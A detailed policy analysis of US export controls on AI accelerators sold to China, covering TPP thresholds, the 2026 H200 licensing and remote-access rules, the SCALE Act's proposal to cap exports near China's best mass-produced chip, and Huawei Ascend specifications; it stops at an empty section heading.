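# Setting AI chip export limits relative to China's best domestic accelerators

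## How US export rules measure AI chips and what China may buy

The United States controls which artificial intelligence chips companies may sell to China. Since October 2022 it has done this mainly with fixed performance thresholds, and a chip that exceeds them needs a government licence. Some members of Congress want to replace these thresholds with a limit set at roughly the level of the best AI chip China manufactures in quantity, so that the limit would rise as Chinese chips improved. Whether this is a good idea depends on which Chinese chip is used, how it is measured, and how far above it exports may go. Those choices make sense only in comparison with the current rules.

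Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the AI chips that most of the world's developers want, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. Huawei, a telecommunications and electronics group, is China's leading designer of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules and decides on licence applications.

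### What the chips do

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic that makes up most of an AI model's computation, which is multiplying large grids of numbers and summing the results. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, divides this work into training, in which developers build a model by passing vast amounts of data through it, and inference, in which they run the finished model to answer users. Training and inference place their heaviest demands on different parts of a chip.

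During training, the chip applies each of the model's weights, its stored numbers, to thousands of words at a time. It therefore does a lot of arithmetic for each read from memory, and its raw computing speed is usually the limit. A large training run is too big for one chip, so developers split it across thousands, which must combine their corrections to the weights after every step. A chip that finishes its share early sits idle until the other results arrive, so training speed also depends on interconnect bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can exchange with other chips each second.

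Inference depends more heavily on memory. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each token. Nvidia's H200 has a memory bandwidth (the amount of data it can move to and from memory each second) of 4,800 gigabytes per second. For a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, reading the weights takes about 15 milliseconds, which limits a single answer to about 68 tokens per second. The arithmetic for one token takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, has less than a sixth of the H200's arithmetic speed but 4,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, so its limit is still 57 tokens per second. In practice, operators serve many users at once, so the chip does more arithmetic each time it reads the weights, and the H20 falls further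 behind. Even so, a rule based only on arithmetic speed will rank the H20 much lower than a buyer who wants to run models would.

### How the rules count speed

Arithmetic is nonetheless what the main US thresholds count. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the original controls of October 2022, rests on a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

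TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, and bit length is the size of the numbers it works on. The factor of 2 follows the industry's habit of counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations. Data sheets already count this way, so TPP is the advertised operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length. The H20 performs about 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 2,368 (148 × 16). It performs 296 trillion on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP (296 × 8). The formula includes bit length so that a chip doesn't score higher for doubling its rate on numbers half as long. If the results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

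Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, excluding silicon with older kinds of transistor. This measure stops designers from avoiding the TPP limit by splitting a powerful processor into several small ones. For data-centre chips, the two measures combine as follows.

| TPP | Performance density | Control band |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | upper |
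| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | upper |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | lower |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | lower |

The 4,800 figure is based on Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, which has a TPP of 4,992. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by McGuire, says the 2022 controls targeted any chip equal to or better than the A100. Khawam writes that Nvidia designed the H20 specifically to fall below the thresholds. The H20's TPP is 2,368, 32 points short of 2,400, so the third row of the table doesn't cover it. Dividing 2,368 by the 814 square millimetres of silicon in Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips gives a density of 2.9, so the fourth row doesn't cover it either.

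Neither memory bandwidth nor interconnect speed appears in the table. The 2022 controls included an interconnect test, and Nvidia responded with a chip that kept the A100's arithmetic performance but had slower links. BIS dropped the test in 2023. It did not restrict memory bandwidth, so a chip quite well suited to inference could be exported to China without a licence.

### Licences, the H20 and the H200

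If a chip crosses a threshold, the exporter must apply for a licence, and the result depends heavily on the review standard. Under a policy of denial, BIS refuses the application. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant makes a strong enough case for approval. Under case-by-case review, it has no default answer and weighs the application on its facts. For some chips in the lower band, the 2023 rule let exporters give BIS advance notice instead of applying for a full licence. Until January 2026, the standard for powerful data-centre chips bound for China was a presumption of denial, which in practice kept them out.

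The licence requirement depends on the customer as well as the destination. A supplier needs a licence to sell to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the chips are for a data centre in, say, Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced this rule in November 2023 and restated it in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

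US policy on specific chips has changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced a ban on H20 sales, then reversed it a few months later. According to Khawam, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that it was better to have Chinese AI systems run on American chips, which preserves US leverage, than to push China into building its own with a ban. Beijing then told Chinese companies not to buy the H20. In December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200 in return for a payment to the US government. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes the H200 as Nvidia's second-best chip.

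This was a large step. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who opposes the sales, puts the H200 at over six times the processing power of the H20 and nine times more than the 2023 thresholds permit. The second figure seems to use the lowest threshold in the table, 1,600, but the H200's processing power is still a little over three times the 4,800 threshold.

### The January 2026 rule

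The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its licence review policy to allow H200 exports, without raising the thresholds. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, keeps the licence requirement and changes the review standard to case-by-case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. This adds memory bandwidth to the rules, but only as a condition for the more lenient review.

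| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | about 2,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | about 15,800 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | about 20,900 | 6,000 |
| January 2026 ceiling | | under 21,000 | under 6,500 |

AMD's MI325X falls below the TPP ceiling by less than half a percent. The rule gives it and the H200 as examples, and BIS evidently set the ceilings to fit products already on the market. The rule does not mention what Chinese firms can make.

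An exporter seeking case-by-case review must certify that several conditions are met. The chip must already be on sale in the United States. Exports must not delay US customers' orders or take factory capacity from chips meant for them. The total TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half the total TPP of that product shipped to US customers since its launch. Samples from every shipment must be tested in the United States by an independent laboratory headquartered there. The buyer may not be a military or intelligence user, and must describe its physical security and how it screens customers who would use the chips remotely. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also list the intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

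Lenient review covers only exports from the United States. Shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial, including H200s sent to China directly from Taiwan, where TSMC makes them. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains how this restriction works with the 25 percent import tariff that the president put on the H200 and the MI325X the day after BIS issued the rule. Chips bound for China enter the United States for testing, incur the tariff, and are then exported. Taxing the chips as imports may also get around the constitutional bar on taxing exports. Only those two chips fall under both the rule and the tariff, so CNAS expected licences for them but not for the other models that are technically within the ceilings.

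Some of these conditions are easier to verify than others. A laboratory can check a chip's speed, and BIS can compare shipments with the 50 percent cap. Promises about end users are harder to verify because, as CNAS points out, a Chinese buyer can pass chips on once they are inside the country, and Chinese law obliges firms such as Alibaba to assist the military and security services whose access they would be screening for. It is also hard to see how an exporter could honestly certify that no factory capacity moves away from American customers, when TSMC's chief executive had said its most advanced capacity was about a third of demand. The administration can also rewrite the rule, or license sales beyond it, at any time.

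### What China has bought

In late February 2026, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By mid-July, a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong, commerce official Jeffrey Kessler said, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. Most of each company's US-licensed allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips, still had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

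AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that sales then picked up, with Nvidia selling China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products (the family that includes the H200) in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume. By then, Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, and several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. Around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

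Dividing $2.4 billion by 600,000 gives $4,000 a chip, but an H200 sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Either Nvidia had not booked most of the Hong Kong stock as sales by late October, or the estimate of 600,000 chips is too high. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules a chip in a Hong Kong warehouse has already reached China. It therefore seems clear that the holdup was on the Chinese side.

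As of early December 2026, US rules still allow licensed sales of AI chips to China, but Nvidia is not shipping any under those licenses. Any limit Congress sets caps only what American firms may offer, and Beijing decides separately how much of that to let in.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies have also been able to use American chips by renting them over a network from somebody else's data centre. Export controls apply to goods that cross a border, and a rented chip stays where it is. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that lawmakers complained this let China sidestep the restrictions, and that the House had already passed a bill to close the gap.

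Before the Senate acted, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will review applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products for shoppers and posts for social media users. It also adds a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. American-owned companies there can avoid this requirement by reporting.

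Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined TPP of more than 12,000,000, at one data centre or across several that operate as a unit. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach that total, a small installation by the standards of companies that train large models. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres that already served Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The firm expects argument over BIS's assertions about whether such arrangements were legal in the past.

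### Three ways to set a limit

Every figure so far, from 1,600 to 12,000,000, is a fixed number. Fixed numbers have the advantage of letting an exporter know where a product stands. But a competent design team can design a chip to fit within them, as the H20 shows. The Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* notes that static thresholds soon become outdated as technology changes and need repeated adjustment. Several pending bills would nevertheless write fixed numbers into statute.

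A limit can instead be set relative to America's best chip. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the policy this way in July 2025, when he defended H20 sales by saying China was getting only the fourth-best American product. Five months later the president approved sales of the second-best. A chip's rank depends on which products one lists and when a new version counts as a new chip. Generations are a little less ambiguous. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, dates the H200 and the MI325X to 2024 and places them one architectural generation back. A bigger problem is that such a limit rises whenever Nvidia releases something new, regardless of progress in China. McGuire calculates from Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans that Nvidia's best chip, about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, will be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. If that is roughly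 right, a limit set a constant distance behind Nvidia's best chip would allow sales of chips increasingly far ahead of anything China could make.

The remaining method sets the limit relative to China's best chip. Officials would choose a Chinese chip as the benchmark and allow exports up to some margin above or below its performance. The limit would rise only when Huawei's chips improve, regardless of Nvidia's progress. The rationale is that selling China a chip it can already make adds little to its capabilities. US rules already apply similar reasoning in one set of end-use controls, where BIS reviews an application case by case if a foreign product outside those controls performs the same function, but this only softens the review of individual applications. The SCALE Act, a House bill of April 2026, would set a general ceiling at 110 percent of the performance of the best chip that China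 produces at scale.

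## The proposals to tie the limit to Chinese chips

The SCALE Act grew out of the dispute over the H20. Its sponsor, John Moolenaar, is a Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, which investigates and makes recommendations but cannot advance bills. He had supported the administration's ban on H20 sales in April 2025. When Nvidia announced in July that it would apply to resume the sales, he objected in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, where he first proposed a limit tied to Chinese chips.

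### The letters of July and August 2025

In his letter of 18 July, Moolenaar asked Commerce to set "a floating technical benchmark" slightly above current Chinese capability (House Select Committee on China, 2025). He wrote that the controls exist to keep China's military from developing advanced AI, so officials should compare the H20 with the chips that Chinese firms can supply in quantity. He called it "the wrong comparison" to rank the H20 among American chips, as much of the public argument had done.

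He did not say how to measure that capability, and the H20 shows why the choice of measure matters. Moolenaar wrote that the chip significantly outperformed anything Huawei could make, particularly in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside an AI chip. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace put the H200 about 32 percent ahead of Huawei's Ascend 910C in processing power and 50 percent ahead in memory bandwidth. That implies a TPP of about 12,000 for the 910C and a memory bandwidth of about 3,200 gigabytes per second. The H20 has a quarter more memory bandwidth than that, but only a fifth of the TPP. On these figures, Moolenaar was right about memory but wrong about processing power. A benchmark based on the 910C would have let the H20 through if officials measured TPP and blocked it if they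 measured memory bandwidth.

Four days later Moolenaar gave two speeches in Washington. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Resuming NVIDIA's AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025), he agreed that H20 sales help make US technology the global standard and earn money for the next generation of chips, but he objected that the H20 far exceeded what China could produce. He presented the benchmark as a compromise that would let American firms keep customers in China without letting the Chinese military advance rapidly using American hardware.

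In a second letter to Lutnick, which the House Select Committee on China published in late August, Moolenaar developed the idea into what he called a rolling technical threshold. It would let American firms sell chips that were at most "a marginal improvement" over the most advanced chip that China makes at a commercially relevant scale. BIS would define the threshold using TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. Moolenaar described all four as measures BIS already used, but BIS's general thresholds for AI chips at the time included only the first two. US intelligence agencies would assess China's chips and production capacity every year, and would need at least medium confidence in their findings.

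In the August letter, Moolenaar also proposed a limit on quantity, because a buyer can network many weaker chips together to get the computing power of fewer strong ones. The limit would hold China's aggregate compute to 10 percent of the US total, counting both the chips China makes and the chips it imports. BIS would assess each licence application by how much compute it would add to China's aggregate.

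He proposed the same performance threshold for chips that Chinese customers rent from American cloud companies as for chips they buy. The cloud companies would check who their customers were, log each job, and turn away military users and anyone trying to train a frontier model. Finally, American buyers would have priority over Chinese ones.

The committee's announcement, *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* (2025), presents a single threshold as a way both to keep China dependent and to limit its capability. The August letter suggests that only a narrow range of chips would serve both goals. In it, Moolenaar warned that selling China "even moderately better chips" than its own would directly undermine American cloud companies and AI developers, yet he wanted to sell chips that were marginally better, and he gave no figure for "moderately" or "marginally."

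### From the letters to a bill

Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8306, the *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April 2026, after the president had approved H200 sales and BIS had issued the January rule. In a report the same month, the House Select Committee on China urged Congress to pass the bill so that China could not import advanced American chips before it was producing equivalent chips in volume. The report does not present the bill as a way to keep China buying American chips.

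The bill's statement of policy commits the United States to keeping adversaries reliant on American and allied suppliers, partly by "crowding out their domestic markets with United States AI hardware". It also commits the United States to stopping any adversary from approaching parity in total AI hardware. The operative provisions serve the second aim, but none would bring about the crowding out.

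The bill's restrictions apply to exports to any "entity of concern". This includes companies organised or based in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba, and any company in which persons from those countries hold more than 10 percent of the ultimate ownership. Existing rules depend on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The existing China restriction would not cover a French company in which a Chinese citizen holds an 11 percent stake, but the bill would treat that company as an entity of concern.

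### The procedure, step by step

The deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 180 | Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence publish performance metrics |
| 270 | They report to Congress on AI hardware in China and the other countries of concern |
| 365 | Commerce sets the first export limit |
| Every year after that | Commerce sets the limit again |
| About 1,000 | Commerce may begin to change the metrics, 24 months after the first report |

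The metrics must include processing power, interconnect bandwidth and memory. The bill leaves out performance density, the fourth metric in the August letter, though Commerce may add others. Commerce must publish the metrics and send Congress a classified annex with whatever it cannot release.

For each metric, the report to Congress must estimate how much AI hardware is in each country of concern every quarter, and separate the chips that local firms designed from imports. It must also count the hardware that Chinese and other listed entities own abroad or can legally rent there. It then expresses the total as a percentage of the hardware in the United States and compares the most advanced Chinese chip with the world's best.

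Commerce uses these findings to set the export limit at no more than 110 percent of the performance of the most capable Chinese chip that qualifies as a benchmark. To qualify, a chip must be in "sustained serial production" at a volume that could meet at least 25 percent of annual demand for AI hardware among all entities of concern. Prototypes and small demonstration runs don't count. Commerce must refuse applications for chips above the limit under a policy of denial. The same limit applies to remote access.

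If no Chinese chip passes the production test, Commerce must deny every export application, even for weak chips. The rule is therefore strictest when China's chip industry is weakest, which is also when American chips would face the least local competition and could most easily crowd out Chinese ones. This fits the aim in the committee's April report much better than the aim of keeping China dependent.

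Commerce may not lower a limit the year after setting it unless it tells Congress in writing that the reduction is necessary to address a specific national security threat.

The aggregate cap from the August letter remains, but it falls from Moolenaar's original 10 percent to 5 percent. Commerce must presume denial if a sale would push the total AI hardware of all countries of concern above 5 percent of the amount in the United States. This total covers more hardware than Moolenaar's did because it includes Chinese-made chips and chips abroad that Chinese companies can rent. China may already be over the new cap. The cap is less absolute than the performance limit because an applicant can try to overcome a presumption of denial.

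An applicant that meets both limits must then certify five things. Four largely repeat conditions of the January 2026 rule: protection for American orders and factory capacity; exports of each chip capped at half of its US shipments; no military users and screening of remote customers; and independent testing of every shipment. The fifth is that cloud companies that buy the chips will not give models trained on the chips to customers the application doesn't name, or let prohibited parties use those models remotely. According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), the preference for American buyers was the core of his GAIN AI Act, which passed the Senate in 2025, and the administration then built it into the January rule.

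### A ceiling, with no duty to sell

*Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026), the committee's summary, describes exports as "permitted only up to 110 percent" of what adversaries can make at scale. A chip below that ceiling would still need a licence, which the Commerce Department could refuse, though a reader of the summary could easily conclude otherwise. Under Section 4 of the bill, nothing in the act may be construed to direct the Secretary of Commerce to approve a licence or relax existing controls. The summary does mention that other restrictions would remain, including those on the Entity List, Commerce's list of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive US goods.

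The words "not to exceed" give Commerce further freedom, since it could comply by setting the limit at 110 percent of the benchmark chip, 100 percent or 60 percent. Its first choice would be especially important because the limit is easy to raise later but can be lowered only with the written finding. A cautious Secretary would therefore start low. Neither the letters nor the bill explains why the maximum is 110 percent rather than, for example, 105 or 125.

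MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, misstated the limit when it wrote that American companies could sell chips "up to 110% more powerful" than the ones adversaries make at scale. The bill allows 1.1 times the benchmark's performance, but a chip that is 110 percent more powerful has 2.1 times. If the benchmark had a TPP of 12,000, roughly that of the Ascend 910C, the bill's ceiling would be 13,200 and Commerce would have to refuse the H200, at about 15,800. Under MeriTalk's wording, the ceiling would be 25,200, and both the H200 and AMD's MI325X would fall below it.

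The certification on US shipments further restricts which chips could be exported, an effect the committee's summary does not mention. An exporter must certify that the total processing performance it sends to entities of concern is no more than half of what it has shipped to American customers in "the same hardware", so it could not send them any chip that has no American sales. This would rule out the H20, which Nvidia designed only for China, and, it seems, any successor tailored to fall just under the limit. Nvidia could offer such a chip in the US too, but it would have to sell two there for every one it exported, and American buyers can get much better chips.

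That leaves older products with a long record of American sales. The January rule contains a similar condition, which can allow large numbers. CNAS estimated that US customers had bought about 1.7 million H200s, which would let China have up to 850,000. But an older product will match the ceiling only by chance. If the ceiling is 13,200 TPP, the H200 is too powerful, and the A100 has well under half the permitted TPP. The best chip an American company could sell under the bill might therefore be much worse than the Chinese benchmark.

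### Problems in the drafting

Commerce must reset the limit every year based on the findings of the report to Congress, but the bill does not require a report every year. The report is due within 90 days of "each update" to the metrics, and Commerce may not change the metrics until 24 months after the first report. Taken literally, these rules are circular, since the first report is due only after an update and the first update can come only after a report. A court or an agency would probably treat the original publication of the metrics as an update, which gives the date in the table. Even then, no second report would be due for about two years, so the second yearly limit, and perhaps the third, would rest on the same data as the first. The bill's statement of policy calls for a yearly assessment, so Moolenaar clearly intended one. The simplest fix is to require the report every year.

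The rule against lowering the limit conflicts with other parts of the bill. Suppose a strong Chinese chip passes the production test in the first year, but demand then grows faster than its output, and in the second year only an older, weaker chip still meets a quarter of demand. Commerce must keep the limit within 110 percent of the weaker chip, but it may not lower the limit without identifying a specific threat to national security, and a change in Chinese production figures would hardly qualify. The ban on lowering begins with the words "in no case", so it would probably prevail. If no chip passes in the second year, Commerce must deny every application while the old limit formally remains in place, which is odd but workable.

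Two cross-references point to the wrong subsection. The certifications apply to applications that Commerce reviews under the limit "established under subsection (d)(1)", but subsection (d) covers changes to the metrics, and the limit is in subsection (c). The provision on notifying Congress of such changes contains the same mistake. An exporter who wanted to avoid the certifications could argue that, as written, they apply to no applications.

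One of the required metrics is "memory capacity bandwidth", which is not a recognised quantity. The term combines two separate measures, memory bandwidth and memory capacity (how much data a chip can hold). The August letter asked for bandwidth, while the committee's summary of the bill refers to capacity. A Chinese chip could do well on one and poorly on the other, so the choice between them could change what American firms may sell.

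The bill defines AI hardware mainly by the existing export control categories, which creates two more problems. The bill grew out of a complaint about the H20, but that chip falls below the categories' thresholds and would be covered only if the Secretary designated it separately. The categories also include whole computers, and the bill compares one "item" with another without requiring that both be of the same kind. An exporter might argue that a single American chip should be compared with a Chinese cabinet holding hundreds of chips.

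The bill counts hardware as indigenous production only if a Chinese or other listed entity designs it and a factory in China fabricates it. But the House Select Committee on China reports that TSMC made nearly three million chiplets, small pieces of silicon that go into a larger processor, for a Chinese design firm that diverted them to Huawei for its Ascend 910B. The bill doesn't specify how to treat a processor that a Chinese company assembles in China with silicon made in Taiwan, which could determine which chips are eligible as the benchmark.

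Its reach over cloud services is also uncertain, because access over a network counts only if the Secretary finds that it could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. Without that finding, rented chips could fall outside the limit. The committee's position on renting has hardened. In August 2025, Moolenaar argued that controlled cloud access would help lock Chinese customers into American technology, but the committee's April 2026 report recommends prohibiting that access. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar welcomed the November rule that requires licences for data centres serving Chinese companies.

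The aggregate cap is loosely worded. It applies if approving a licence would "cause" the total to exceed 5 percent. If China's stock is already above that level, an exporter could argue that one more sale would not cause the total to exceed it. That reading would defeat the purpose of the cap, and Commerce would surely reject it, but the text does not rule it out.

Either the House Foreign Affairs Committee or the Senate Banking Committee could stop Commerce from modifying or removing a metric by sending a written objection. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that let a single chamber of Congress veto executive decisions, so a veto by a single committee would be unlikely to survive a legal challenge.

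### Ahead of China's best chip, level with it, or behind

A limit tied to Chinese chips can be set slightly above the benchmark, level with it or below it. Moolenaar has consistently argued for setting it slightly above. This would help American companies sell chips in China, because Beijing is pressing Chinese companies to buy domestic chips and they need some reason to prefer an American one.

Others want to sell China better chips than its own without tying the limit to a Chinese benchmark. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* recommends letting Nvidia and AMD sell "highly capable (though not the most capable)" chips, so that Chinese firms have less economic incentive to improve theirs. Nvidia argues, according to Tom's Hardware's *Senators lobby for SAFE Chips Act*, that it must be able to offer reasonably competitive products with capped performance,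 or Huawei and smaller Chinese designers will take over their home market and then expand abroad. Either position could justify selling chips far more than 10 percent better than Huawei's.

Two days before Moolenaar introduced his bill, Phillips-Robins and Tan published an article arguing for parity, which would allow exports of American chips that match the latest widely available Chinese ones. Phillips-Robins had advised Gina Raimondo, Commerce Secretary under President Biden. Under the parity proposal, American designers could compete with Huawei, but Chinese developers would not automatically benefit each time American chips improved. Like Moolenaar, Phillips-Robins and Tan would ignore chips that China cannot make in commercial quantities, so Chinese firms could not raise the limit by building a powerful prototype.

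The gap between parity and 110 percent on performance is small. Chips often improve by much more than 10 percent between generations, so the choice of benchmark chip could easily matter more than the margin. The two proposals differ far more on quantity. Phillips-Robins and Tan suggest keeping total US compute at perhaps eight or nine times China's, a little below their estimate of the current ratio. That would let China have about 11 to 12.5 percent of the US total, at least twice what the SCALE Act's cap allows.

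Phillips-Robins and Tan also doubt that a yearly intelligence estimate can support this kind of rule. They argue that US spy agencies are not set up for this kind of commercial intelligence, and that an error would affect a whole year's orders and last for several years, because the chips stay in use that long. The available estimates differ widely. The administration put Huawei's capacity for 2025 at 200,000 Ascend chips, while SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, put it at about 800,000. A difference that large could decide whether a chip passes the SCALE Act's production test. Phillips-Robins and Tan don't think this rules out a relative limit, and their own compute ratio depends on similar estimates. They want policymakers to decide whether selling too much or too little would be worse, and to set the numbers accordingly.

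Nobody prominent appears to have proposed setting the limit a fixed margin below China's best chip. The nearest thing is the SAFE Chips Act, a Senate bill that would hold sales at about the level of the H20 for 30 months, according to Tom's Hardware. American exports would therefore fall further behind as Chinese chips improved. The H20 already trails the 910C in arithmetic speed, though not in memory bandwidth. There is a reasonable argument for deliberately setting the limit below Chinese performance. When domestic chips are scarce, Chinese companies will buy inferior foreign ones, so American firms can still make sales. But those purchases add to China's total compute. Commerce could adopt this approach under the SCALE Act as written by setting its first limit below 100 percent.

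### Progress in Congress

The SCALE Act has made little headway. The House referred it to the Foreign Affairs and Intelligence committees. In June 2026, the American Institute of Physics' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* (2026) listed no cosponsors. Moolenaar was still promoting the bill early that month, saying in a House Select Committee on China publication that it complemented Commerce's action against sales to Chinese companies abroad. By August, the bill was still in committee and had received no votes, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 8306 (119th) Bill Overview* (2026).

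Other chip bills have moved faster. In April the Foreign Affairs Committee approved several export control measures, including the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, according to *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*. The committee also unanimously passed a bill that would have federal agencies study whether the chip controls work, according to the Office of Representative Greg Stanton's *Stanton-Led Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act Passes House Foreign Affairs Committee Unanimously*.

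The annual defence bill is the most likely route to enactment this year. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, lists three measures that senators planned to include: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. Conservative groups pressed House leaders for the same three in August, though Semafor reported that the White House opposed them. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for including a set of chip bills, presumably the same ones, in the final package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

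The AI OVERWATCH Act would write the January rule's controls on AI chips into law, including its fixed ceilings. Moolenaar's committee recommends passing it alongside the SCALE Act. The two are compatible because section 4 prevents the SCALE Act from loosening any other control. If Congress passed both, an exporter would have to stay under whichever ceiling was lower.

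## Which Chinese chip sets the benchmark

Under the SCALE Act, the export limit depends on which Chinese chips pass the production test. Three Huawei models could plausibly pass it at the end of 2026. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's 2025 flagship, has about 1.5 times the processing power of either of the two models that followed it. If the 910C passes, it sets the limit on processing power. If only a newer model passes, that limit is about a third lower. If none of the three passes, Commerce must refuse every application.

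### Huawei's Ascend chips

| Chip | Available | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Interconnect (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B | 2023 | about 6,000 | 64 | about 1,600 | – |
| 910C | early 2025 | 12,000 to 12,500 | 128 | 3,200 | 784 |
| 950PR | early 2026 | 8,000 | 112 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| 950DT | late 2026 | 8,000 | 144 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 960DT | early 2027 (planned) | about 16,000 | 288 | 9,600 | about 2,200 |
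| 960PR | third quarter of 2027 (planned) | up to 32,000 | – | – | about 2,200 |
| 970 | late 2028 (planned) | 32,000 | – | 14,400 | 4,000 |

Huawei publishes operations per second, so the TPP figures here are calculated from those. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, rated the 950 series at 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 2,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers. Both give a TPP of 8,000. Xu rated a system of 384 910C chips at up to 300,000 trillion operations per second, or 781 trillion per chip. If those are 16-bit operations, the 910C's TPP is 12,500, slightly more than the 12,000 implied by Phillips-Robins and Tan's comparison with the H200. TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025) reports that each 910C combines two 910B chips, so the 910B's specifications are roughly half the 910C's.

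The 950 is weaker than the 910C in arithmetic but has 2.5 times the interconnect bandwidth. Its two versions use the same silicon but different memory. The 950PR is for recommender systems and for prefill, the stage of inference in which a chip processes the user's prompt before generating a response. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic and relatively little memory bandwidth. The 950DT is for training and for generating the response. The 950PR also fell short of the roadmap, in which Xu had promised it for early 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, lists it with 128 gigabytes of memory and 1,600 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, but TrendForce cites Chinese reports that it launched with 112 gigabytes and 1,400 gigabytes per second. The lower bandwidth figure is less than half that of the 910C.

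The 950DT is very new. The first cluster built from it started operating in mid-November 2026 in a city on China's southern coast, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026).

Huawei originally planned the 960 for the end of 2027. In September 2026 it split the chip into two versions and brought both forward, with the 960DT due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to Reuters' *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026). ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports that the 960DT has 2.4 times its predecessor's memory bandwidth. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the 960PR's speed on 4-bit numbers is double what Huawei had announced. That would be about 8,000 trillion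 operations per second, or a TPP of 32,000. Since the US formula takes the highest result at any bit length, this change could double the chip's official rating.

### Other Chinese designers

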